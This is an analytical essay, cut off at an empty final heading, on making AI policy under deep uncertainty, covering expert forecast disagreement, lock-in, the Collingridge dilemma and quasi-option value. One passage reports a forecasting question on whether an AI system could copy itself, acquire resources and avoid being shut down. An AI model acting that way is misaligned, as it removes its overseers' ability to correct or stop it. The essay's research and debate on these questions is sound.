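# Policy under deep uncertainty about transformative technology: why expert disagreement argues against committing to one path

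## What deep uncertainty is and how the argument runs

Governments often have to make policy for a technology before anyone knows what it will do. Policymakers can plan around a forecast when experts agree on it, but experts disagree about artificial intelligence (AI). One group of experts may tell a science minister that they expect AI to automate most research within a few years, while another, equally well-informed group expects decades of gradual change.

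The two forecasts call for opposite policies. If research is about to be automated, the minister might reasonably close half of the country's doctoral programmes, because the jobs will be gone before the students graduate. If change will be gradual, closing them would be a mistake that takes a generation to repair. When she cannot tell which forecast is right, the usual advice in the literature is to choose a policy she can revise later. How well that advice works depends on several assumptions, some of which are weaker than they seem.

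AI matters here as a possible transformative technology, meaning one that could change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Knight (1921) pointed out in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that a business can plan without knowing how any single venture will turn out, as long as it knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Over many ventures, the losses average out into a fixed cost, much like an insurance premium. Knight called this measurable kind of ignorance "risk" and kept "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the odds. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), gives car crashes as an example of risk, because accident records are ample. Its example of uncertainty is long-term global economic growth, for which any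 stated probability would be unreliable and impossible to check.

Measuring odds requires a group of similar cases to count. Knight observed that it is generally impossible to form such a group under uncertainty, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Transformative technology is such a situation. The definition above names only two precedents, which are too few to estimate odds reliably.

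Deep uncertainty is a broader idea than Knight's. The standard definition comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the American research institute RAND. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the models that describe how the main forces shaping the future relate to each other
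- the probabilities to put on the key variables in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

The minister probably has trouble with all three. Her advisers disagree about whether AI that helps with research will also speed up progress in AI, so they also assign different probabilities to what might happen. Even if they agreed on a forecast, she would still have to decide how to weigh earlier cures against the livelihoods of the people who now look for them.

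The words "cannot agree on" matter because the minister can face deep uncertainty even when no expert feels uncertain. Each expert may hold a forecast with a narrow range, but the forecasts differ and she has no accepted way of choosing among them.

A policymaker can put a number on the disagreement, say fifty-fifty, and pick the policy with the best expected result. But experts who dispute each other's models will also dispute her number, and the best policy may change with it. Plans tuned to a single forecast also have a poor record. Kalra and colleagues describe 1970s projections of American energy use in 2000, which extended a relationship that had held for a century. Nearly all were far too high, because the 1973 oil shock set off large gains in efficiency. Short-range forecasts also miss. Economists surveyed for the US Federal Reserve gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would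 contain the next year's growth. Between 1993 and 2010, growth fell outside the range in six years out of eighteen, when about two misses would have been expected. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds a political objection, that advice built on predictions can undermine trust when experts and decision-makers are both sure to be surprised.

None of this requires the minister to stop using probabilities. Even if she is comfortable putting the odds at fifty-fifty, she has a reason to give up something for option value, the value of being able to choose later, after learning more. The case for revisable policy therefore depends less on the philosophy of probability than some of its advocates suggest.

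### Lock-in, and policies that last or change

Reversibility is how easily and quickly people can undo a decision and its effects. The effects are usually harder to undo than the decision itself. The minister could cancel her order closing the doctoral programmes in an afternoon, but that would not bring back the supervisors who had retired or emigrated.

Lock-in is the extreme case, in which leaving a chosen path has become impossible or very costly. A dike, for example, encourages people to settle and invest behind it, as Kalra and colleagues note, and if the sea then rises more than the engineers expected and nobody raises the dike, more people are in danger than if it had never been built. Transport links can shape a city's form and economy even after they are obsolete. Lock-in can happen without anyone choosing it, because thousands of people adjust sensibly to an early decision and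 their adjustments make it expensive to change later.

The minister can prepare for several futures at once in two ways. A robust policy does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may be best in none. For example, she could keep the doctoral places and broaden the training, so that graduates find work whether or not AI takes over laboratory work. An adaptive policy states in advance how officials will monitor it, and when and how they will change it. She could keep the places for now, measure each year the share of research that AI systems complete without human help, and announce that the intake will fall by a set amount once that share passes a stated level. An interim policy is less demanding, because it only has to serve for now and leave the main alternatives available, without specifying what would lead her to change it.

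In *Adapt or Perish*, Walker (2014) compares robust and adaptive plans with two cruder approaches. One is to plan for the worst case, which is likely to be very costly and may still fail if the surprise is one the planners did not prepare for. The other is to accept the damage and concentrate on recovering quickly. He thinks fixed robust plans work best when planners can list the plausible futures but cannot say how likely each one is. When they cannot list those futures, the plan generally has to be able to change.

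It would be a mistake for the minister to treat a fixed plan as safe by that standard just because she has only two futures to consider, since both groups of experts could be wrong.

 

In practice, robust and adaptive policies overlap. Lempert and colleagues report that robust strategies are often adaptive, and in their worked case on sustainable development, no fixed strategy proved robust. But an adaptive policy depends on officials continuing to measure and on their successors acting on the results.

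### The Collingridge dilemma

The classic argument against waiting until a technology is better understood comes from the British scholar David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but people usually know too little about its harms to justify steering it. By the time the harms are apparent, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

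Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, the design and use of cars were easy to change, but no one could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the problems, but changing the car means changing many other things that have grown up around it, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

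More study at the start would help less than one might hope. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people build it, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Those same steps make the technology harder to control.

Entrenchment can even produce false evidence that the entrenched choice was right. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle, in which energy planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast looks correct.

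Most attempts to escape the dilemma have tried to improve prediction. Collingridge thought that was hopeless for new technologies and asked instead how to keep a technology changeable once it has matured. His answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. In the definition that Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small harm, which they can remove quickly and at little expense. This requires more than reversibility, because a reversible decision may go uncorrected for years if nobody monitors it.

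He also described warning signs, listed by Genus and Stirling, that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times between a decision and its effect, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. When nobody could say in advance what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake would waste less money. Many small units are more flexible than a few huge ones, but they give up economies of scale, and he accepted that high flexibility is generally expensive.

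### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for revisable policy runs like this:

1. Informed experts hold incompatible models of how the technology will develop.
2. The policymaker cannot tell which model is right.
3. She will learn more before she has to make every decision.
4. Some of her choices cost far more to undo than others.
5. The cost of staying flexible is bearable.

Therefore, other things equal, she should prefer the policy that is easier to correct.

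When two policies look equally good on present knowledge, the minister has reason to prefer the one that is easier to correct. Both perform alike if the choice turns out well, but the correctable one lets her change course if it turns out badly. Its only drawback is whatever she must give up to keep that flexibility, and premise 5 is that she can accept that loss.

Each premise can fail. Premise 1 fails if the experts' models are incompatible only in ways that don't affect the decision. For example, if both groups would advise the minister to keep the doctoral programmes, she can keep them without resolving the experts' disagreement.

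She may also be better able to judge between them than premise 2 implies. Croy notes that people could forecast the consequences of the electric car in 1990 much more accurately than those of the car in 1908, because they had lived with cars for decades. The case for hedging weakens as people know more about a technology's likely consequences.

Premise 3 looks to me like the weak point for AI, 

at least if the experts who expect rapid change are right. Suppose automated research arrives in three years and a new regulator takes five to set up. Then the decision about the regulator is already due, and whatever the minister learns next year comes too late for it. The hedging circle causes a different failure: evidence keeps arriving, but her own earlier policy has shaped it.

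Premise 4 fails when all the options are about equally hard to undo, since ease of correction then gives no reason to choose between them. Croy is also right that it makes no sense to maximise the number of open options, because every decision closes some and opens others, and the number that remain is practically infinite. The minister has to ask instead which alternatives she might want, and how hard it would be to get back to them.

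Croy's objection to premise 5 is more serious. Flexibility costs money, so someone must decide how much to buy. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because neither the foresight nor the instruments existed. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge believed, Croy argues, nobody can estimate the cost of correction either, and the advice is useless in the early period Collingridge meant it for. Collingridge held that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without predicting how the world will treat it.

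That reply works for premise 4. An engineer can compare the lead times and sunk costs of two power stations without forecasting electricity demand. But the reply fails for premise 5, because judging whether flexibility is worth what must be given up for it requires some prediction of how often mistakes will occur and how bad they will be. The argument therefore applies only when the minister knows too little to pick the right model but enough to estimate roughly how much harm her mistakes would do. Croy thinks this is the situation with many technologies, perhaps most. He also points out that when time is short, as in the race to the moon or the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course can be equally or more reasonable. He recommends, more modestly than Collingridge, that some of the alternatives under development be easy to correct, though not necessarily all of them.

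The five premises do not give the minister a licence to wait, because doing nothing is also a policy and has to pass the same test of how easily she could correct it later. It often does badly, because firms go on building and users go on adapting while she waits. Collingridge warned that time itself is a "powerful closer of options". Even so, people sometimes take an argument of this kind as a reason to wait. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) observes that under uncertainty people often do nothing or take steps that make the long-term outlook worse, and Kalra and colleagues note that many who are reluctant to address climate change cite uncertainty as a reason to postpone action.

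The argument favours reversible action. For climate policy, Popper and colleagues suggest a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the reductions from becoming too expensive. The minister could start by requiring laboratories to report how much of their research AI systems carry out. The rule would cost fairly little, a later government could repeal it, and it would immediately start producing the evidence that her advisers lack.

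## Finding out what the experts disagree about

A reporting rule will help the minister only if it measures something her advisers disagree about, and it may not. Two people who give different dates for "human-level AI" may have different machines in mind. They may mean the same machine but disagree about how fast laboratories will improve it. Advisers may also agree on both points but disagree about how much risk to accept for an earlier cure.

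She can sort the disagreement by working through four questions, cheapest first:

1. Do the experts mean the same event, under the same conditions? She can write the event down precisely enough for a stranger to judge whether it has happened, then ask for the forecasts again.
2. Do they disagree about a fact that somebody could measure now, such as how much faster a laboratory works when it uses AI? If so, she can pay for the measurement.
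3. Do they accept the same measurements but hold different models of what causes what? Then she needs a prediction on which the models differ, and which will come true or fail before her decision is due.
4. Would they recommend different policies even if they shared a forecast? That is a disagreement about values. Evidence won't settle it, and experts have no special authority over it.

### What the published dates refer to

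Many AI forecasts that seem to conflict are about different events. Four sets of forecasts come up often. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts several times a year. Its most recent revisions are *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an August sequel, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. Its latest survey came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024 (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The fourth set comes from Metaculus, a website where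 anyone can forecast.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial system beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 (two forecasters) |
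| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
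| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a set of tests, including a Turing test, a school maths exam and an old video game | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": one system passes a harder set, including assembling a model car | Median October 2032 |

The two AI Impacts dates are hard to reconcile. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it is 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the wording may explain part of it. The minister could use this one survey to support either of her advisers.

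Under a looser definition, some experts think the event has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3 per cent of 103 researchers said artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticise another question on Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 95 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defines parity as doing well on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science, which they think reveals little about whether AI can replace a professional.

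The conditions attached to a forecast matter as much as the event it predicts. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that the event happens this century, which the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent, and it doesn't reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project's forecasts instead assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The project said so in August, admitting that this had been unclear before and that some of its forecasters had been assuming it all along. By the time its scenario *AI 2027* came out, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028, but the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

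Readers can also mistake what a number measures. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panel what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The answers are forecasts of vote shares. A panellist who is certain that 60 per cent will choose "slow" is certain that it will be the most common answer, but a reader could take the figure to mean a 60 per cent chance of slow progress. Comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the Institute revised its report after critics pointed out the problem.

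Estimates of catastrophe are harder still to compare, because they cover different outcomes and periods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 per cent, with no time limit in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. The AI Impacts median of 10 per cent covers extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. But the study's examples of catastrophe include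 a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, so an expert could expect a catastrophe in that sense and still think Hubinger's estimate of extinction is far too high.

### What remains when the definitions match

The panel's AGI and the AI Futures Project's most advanced milestone are similar enough to compare. The project's milestone, beating top experts at virtually everything, is harder to reach than the panel's, beating a 90th-percentile professional on 90 per cent of tasks. Yet Lifland and colleagues give the harder milestone a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply about a 20 per cent chance of the easier one by 2039. The panel's extra requirements (a commercial release, a cost limit and agreement among panellists) would delay its date somewhat, and the panel answered six months earlier. But only a very long delay between capability and release could explain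 a gap of more than a decade.

Experts' forecasts vary widely even when they all answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. So better definitions would bring many of the headline dates closer together, by decades in the AI Impacts case, but they would leave a real dispute about how AI will develop.

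Part of that dispute is about a fact, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured in November 2026. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The main result, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in research. On that guess, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues use.

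The result is less solid than the interval suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself would allow anything from 1.3 to 3, and that it warns the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave the minister relying on METR's judgement.

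Even if all the experts accepted the figure, they would still disagree about what follows from it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a causal model in which AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, and years of progress could then happen in months or less, though it treats much of this as uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that a new AI method changes little until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around it. Electric dynamos took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics, because owners first had to redesign their factories. Medicines need trials on people, and self-driving cars had to learn on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds no matter how fast methods improve.

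METR's finding therefore supports the first model but is little evidence against the second. It also suggests that the minister's question is too broad. Research done entirely on computers could change within a few years while research that depends on patients or field seasons continues at about its present speed, so both of her advisers could be right about different doctoral programmes.

### The forecasting record

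It would help if one side had a clearly better record. On tests that a computer can score, people have mostly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the set exhausted as a test. The corrections don't explain a jump of that size.

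The experts' short-range forecasts have also been low. In April and May 2026 the Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to finish four times out of five by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Those who expect rapid change were also too cautious. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues infer from that report. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

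Other forecasts have erred in the opposite direction. In March 2023, a post on the LessWrong forum reported that Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in about two years. By July 2026 their median was August 2028, still about two years away. This is partly because the question requires a particular style of Turing test that hardly anyone now runs. Forecasters put the harder Metaculus milestone ten years away in 2023, and their median has barely moved since, to October 2032. The AI Futures Project judged in August that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. It also conceded that China had probably not merged its AI projects into one national effort, although the scenario had said it would by then.

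The most careful study to report a disappointing result was in biology. Many people had worried that AI models, which do well on written biology tests, would help novices do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The tasks together modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent) completed the core workflow, which was the primary endpoint. The difference was not statistically significant.

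Numbers that small can't rule out a useful amount of help. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that success was about 1.4 times as high with AI. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made novices anywhere from slightly worse to more than twice as good. The models also date from mid-2025.

Forecasters have underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests with easily checked answers, and overestimated how soon it would achieve some results that depend on manual work, institutions or awkwardly worded conditions. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But it supports their view only weakly, because benchmarks produce a result with every new model, while a laboratory trial takes months and can use only the models available when it starts.

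### How much evidence expected soon would settle

The answer to the third question is a prediction on which the experts differ. The minister can estimate in advance how much testing it would help. Suppose one adviser gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will automate most research by 2032, and the other gives 10 per cent. She proposes checking whether an AI system completes a whole research project unaided next year. If one does, the first adviser would go up to 80 per cent and the second to 30. If none does, they would fall to 30 and 5. The gap between them, now 60 points, would shrink to 50 after a success or 25 after a failure. This test is worth running, though it would leave a lot unsettled.

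Real disagreements about AI risk have proved harder to resolve. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, with 11 participants who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg et al., *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The worried group, all specialists, gave a median 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. For eight weeks the two groups read each other's arguments, debated and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

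Neither group moved much towards the other. One of their best questions was whether an outside evaluator would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to a question like this to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40. The two groups differed mostly over how soon AI could do something terrible, and over how much proof an unprecedented claim needs.

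Views can change a little faster than that. In the nine months to spring 2026, the share of the Institute's experts who thought the most likely outcome was that AI would rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38 to 53 per cent. But on the ten-point scale behind that label, 74 per cent of all participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

More evidence can even leave people less sure. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of data should narrow its uncertainty, the project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow. If progress turned out slower than expected, the possible dates would spread over more years. The minister therefore can't assume that the disagreement will be settled by the time she has to decide, which is again the weakness in premise 3.

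### What disagreement is evidence of

Philosophers have asked what a person should do when someone equally able, with the same evidence, reaches a different conclusion. David Christensen's example is two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43 and the other $45, and they have been right equally often in the past. On the conciliatory view, both should become less confident, because each has learned that one of two equally reliable people has made a mistake. On the steadfast view, defended by Thomas Kelly among others, the right response depends on what the evidence supports, so the friend who did the sum correctly need not become less confident just because the other made a mistake.

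The bill is an easy case for conciliation, since the friends agree on how to divide and can check the answer. AI forecasters often disagree about the method itself, and an expert may be reasonable to stay steadfast and keep using a model that has served her well. That doesn't help the minister, who has no forecast of her own to defend. If half of her advisers are 90 per cent sure that AI will automate most research by 2035 and the other half are 90 per cent sure that it won't, then half of them are 90 per cent sure of something false. She should trust the group's stated confidence less, even if she never finds out which half is wrong.

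Agreement can also mislead when experts share their sources. In August, the AI Futures Project extrapolated coding speed, revenue and task length, and found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for automated coding. But the same three people had chosen the inputs for each method. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Kokotajlo had partly deferred to a colleague on one of the numbers. In November, many people shortened their timelines because they had all read the same METR report, so their changes of view count as only one piece of evidence.

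Correlated errors greatly reduce the accuracy gained by averaging many experts' estimates. If all the experts' errors are the same typical size and any two have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* experts is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, the average of the 1,580 people in the AI Impacts analysis is about as accurate as the average of two independent experts. Nobody knows the true correlation, but surveying more people of the same kind would do little to reduce it.

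Survey results also depend on who answers. Only 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the organisation thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Other researchers decline because they object to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explains that he declined an earlier round because he thought many of the questions presupposed an existential threat. Missing both groups could bias the results in either direction.

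Some disagreement is manufactured. In January 1954, American tobacco companies took out an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers to tell smokers that experts did not agree on what caused lung cancer. They set up a research committee and spent decades publicising whatever doubts remained, long after the evidence was overwhelming. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product". The companies only needed officials to think the scientific argument was still going on.

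The minister can check for this by asking who pays the dissenters and whether they make predictions that could be proved wrong. Both sides of the AI timelines debate do fairly well on predictions. The AI Futures Project publicly grades its own scenario, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that would show whether they are wrong. Money is more of a worry, because AI companies can profit both from exaggerating what their products will do and from playing down the dangers, and they control much of the evidence.

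Even honest disagreement can be used as an excuse for inaction, as the tobacco companies used doubt. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial published in The Korea Times in October 2026, argues for calm partly because extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus". That's true, but there is no expert consensus that the danger is negligible either. To its credit, the editorial still asks Congress to require confidential reports of dangerous capabilities and incidents, rather than using the lack of consensus to argue for doing nothing.

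### Averaging probabilities instead of dates

Averaging experts' forecasts can produce a plan built around a year that neither side considers likely. If one group's median date for automated research is 2028 and the other's is 2054, a minister who averages them would plan to have new institutions ready by 2041. The institutions would arrive thirteen years late if the first group is right, and if the second is right, she would have paid for them long before anyone needs them.

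Critics of forecasting sometimes treat this as a reason to give up on probabilities. A Bayesian, who represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, would reply that the minister has averaged the wrong thing. She should average the chances that each group gives to each period:

| | By 2036 | Between 2036 and 2046 | After 2046 or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 92% | 5% | 3% |
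| Second group | 12% | 18% | 70% |
| Equal-weight average | 52% | 11.5% | 36.5% |

Most of the probability lies before or after the decade around 2041, which gets only 11.5 per cent. A minister who compares policies against the bottom row will see that she needs one that works if change comes early and doesn't do too much damage if it comes late.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because she still has to choose the weights. A fair record of past forecasts would help, though the record above includes misses by both camps. The method of averaging matters too. The simple average of the 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent from the adversarial collaboration is about 10 per cent. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 1.7 per cent. Both methods are respectable, but the first result is nearly six times the second, and a policy that is justified at 10 per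 cent may not be at 1.7 per cent.

Xavier (2026) reports in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the OECD treats its scenarios for AI up to 2030 as plausible futures to which probabilities can't be assigned. The scenarios range from a plateau to faster progress, and the OECD thinks current evidence can't rule out any of them. The minister could also decline to assign probabilities, or she could try several sets of weights and see whether her choice changes.

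Zvi reaches a similar conclusion in *Quickly, There's No Time*, though he still gives odds. He read the same METR report as Lifland and colleagues and puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Waiting until 2041 would therefore take too long, and closing half the doctoral programmes now would leave no fallback if those events came later.

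## Working out what an open option is worth

A fallback requires money or time, so the minister needs some idea of how much to give up for one. Economists worked out how to calculate this in the 1970s, while studying what to do with forests and wild land. Their method uses probabilities that her advisers disagree about, but she can use it to see when that disagreement wouldn't change her decision.

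### The cost of deciding everything today

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied when a planner should give up wild land for development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in its simplest form. A planner can build on a tract of land now, which is permanent, or leave it wild. If she leaves it wild, she can choose again later, when she will know what the land is worth developed or wild.

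The usual cost-benefit method replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average and picks the option with the larger total. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have done this. The method values the developed land correctly, because once the planner has built, nothing she learns can change her choice. But it undervalues the wild land, because it assumes she must decide today what to do with it later, when in fact she would build later only if building had turned out to be better.

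Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion from a different case, a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff.

Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value. (The "quasi" is there because an older idea, which does depend on dislike of risk, already had the name "option value".) If W is the later payoff from wild land, D is the later payoff from developed land, and E means the average over all the possible futures, then:

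Quasi-option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

The first term is the planner's expected payoff if she learns before choosing. The second is her expected payoff if she has to choose first. The average of the larger payoffs can't be less than the larger of the two averages, so quasi-option value is never negative. It is zero if nothing she might learn would change her choice.

### An example with two models

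Suppose the minister has to decide whether to license AI systems that run laboratory experiments without human supervision. Optimists have a model in which the systems speed up discovery and rarely go wrong. Pessimists have one in which the systems cause serious accidents. She can permit them permanently, ban them permanently, or adopt an interim policy that lowers the payoff by 10, reveals which model is true, and then lets her make the better choice. The numbers are invented and the units don't matter.

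| Policy | Payoff if the optimists are right | Payoff if the pessimists are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent permission | 100 | −60 |
| Permanent ban | 20 | 40 |
| Interim policy | 100 − 10 = 90 | 40 − 10 = 30 |

At even odds, permission is worth 20, the ban 30 and the interim policy 60. A minister who compared only the two permanent policies would choose the ban, which is worth half as much as the interim policy.

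To find the quasi-option value, she can first leave out the interim policy's cost of 10. If she learns before choosing, she gets 100 or 40, an average of 70. If she chooses first, the best she can get is 30, from the ban. The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value, and it is the most she should pay for the interim policy. Since the policy costs 10, she gains 30.

She can repeat the calculation for other odds:

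| Chance that the optimists are right | Permission | Ban | Interim policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −52 | 39 | 33 |
| 20% | −28 | 36 | 42 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| 85% | 76 | 23 | 81 |
| 95% | 92 | 21 | 87 |

The interim policy is best whenever the chance is between 12.5 and 90 per cent. If the only options were to ban the systems or permit them, an adviser who puts the chance at 20 per cent would ban them and one who puts it at 85 per cent would permit them, but both prefer the interim policy. The minister can therefore act on their advice now, even if they never agree on the odds.

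They do have to agree roughly on the payoffs, which may be hard for people who also disagree about values. But some disagreements about payoffs don't weaken the case for the interim policy. Suppose the pessimists insist that permission would lead to a loss of 600 if they are right, not 60. The interim policy's value doesn't change, because a minister who learns that the pessimists are right never gives permission. Permission becomes less attractive, so the range in which the interim policy is best widens to between 12.5 and about 98 per cent.

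Waiting can be the wrong choice even when quasi-option value is positive. At 95 per cent, learning is still worth 5 to the minister, but waiting for it loses her 10, so she should permit the systems now. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains how to combine quasi-option value with an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. At 80 per cent, permission is worth 68 and a ban 24, so permission passes the ordinary analysis with a net gain of 44. The interim policy is worth 78, or 54 more than the ban. The minister would get 34 of that simply from being able to give permission late, even if she learned nothing, and the other 20 is quasi-option value. Traeger's rule is to go ahead now only if the net gain from doing so exceeds the sum of these two amounts. Since 44 is less than 54, she should choose the interim policy.

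Business economists often use a different measure, from a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. It is the value of the best choice when waiting is possible, minus the value of the best choice when it isn't. At even odds that gives 60 − 30 = 30, compared with a quasi-option value of 40. At 95 per cent it gives zero. Traeger shows that the two measures generally differ, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent, so two estimates of "option value" are comparable only if they use the same measure.

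### When the interim policy loses

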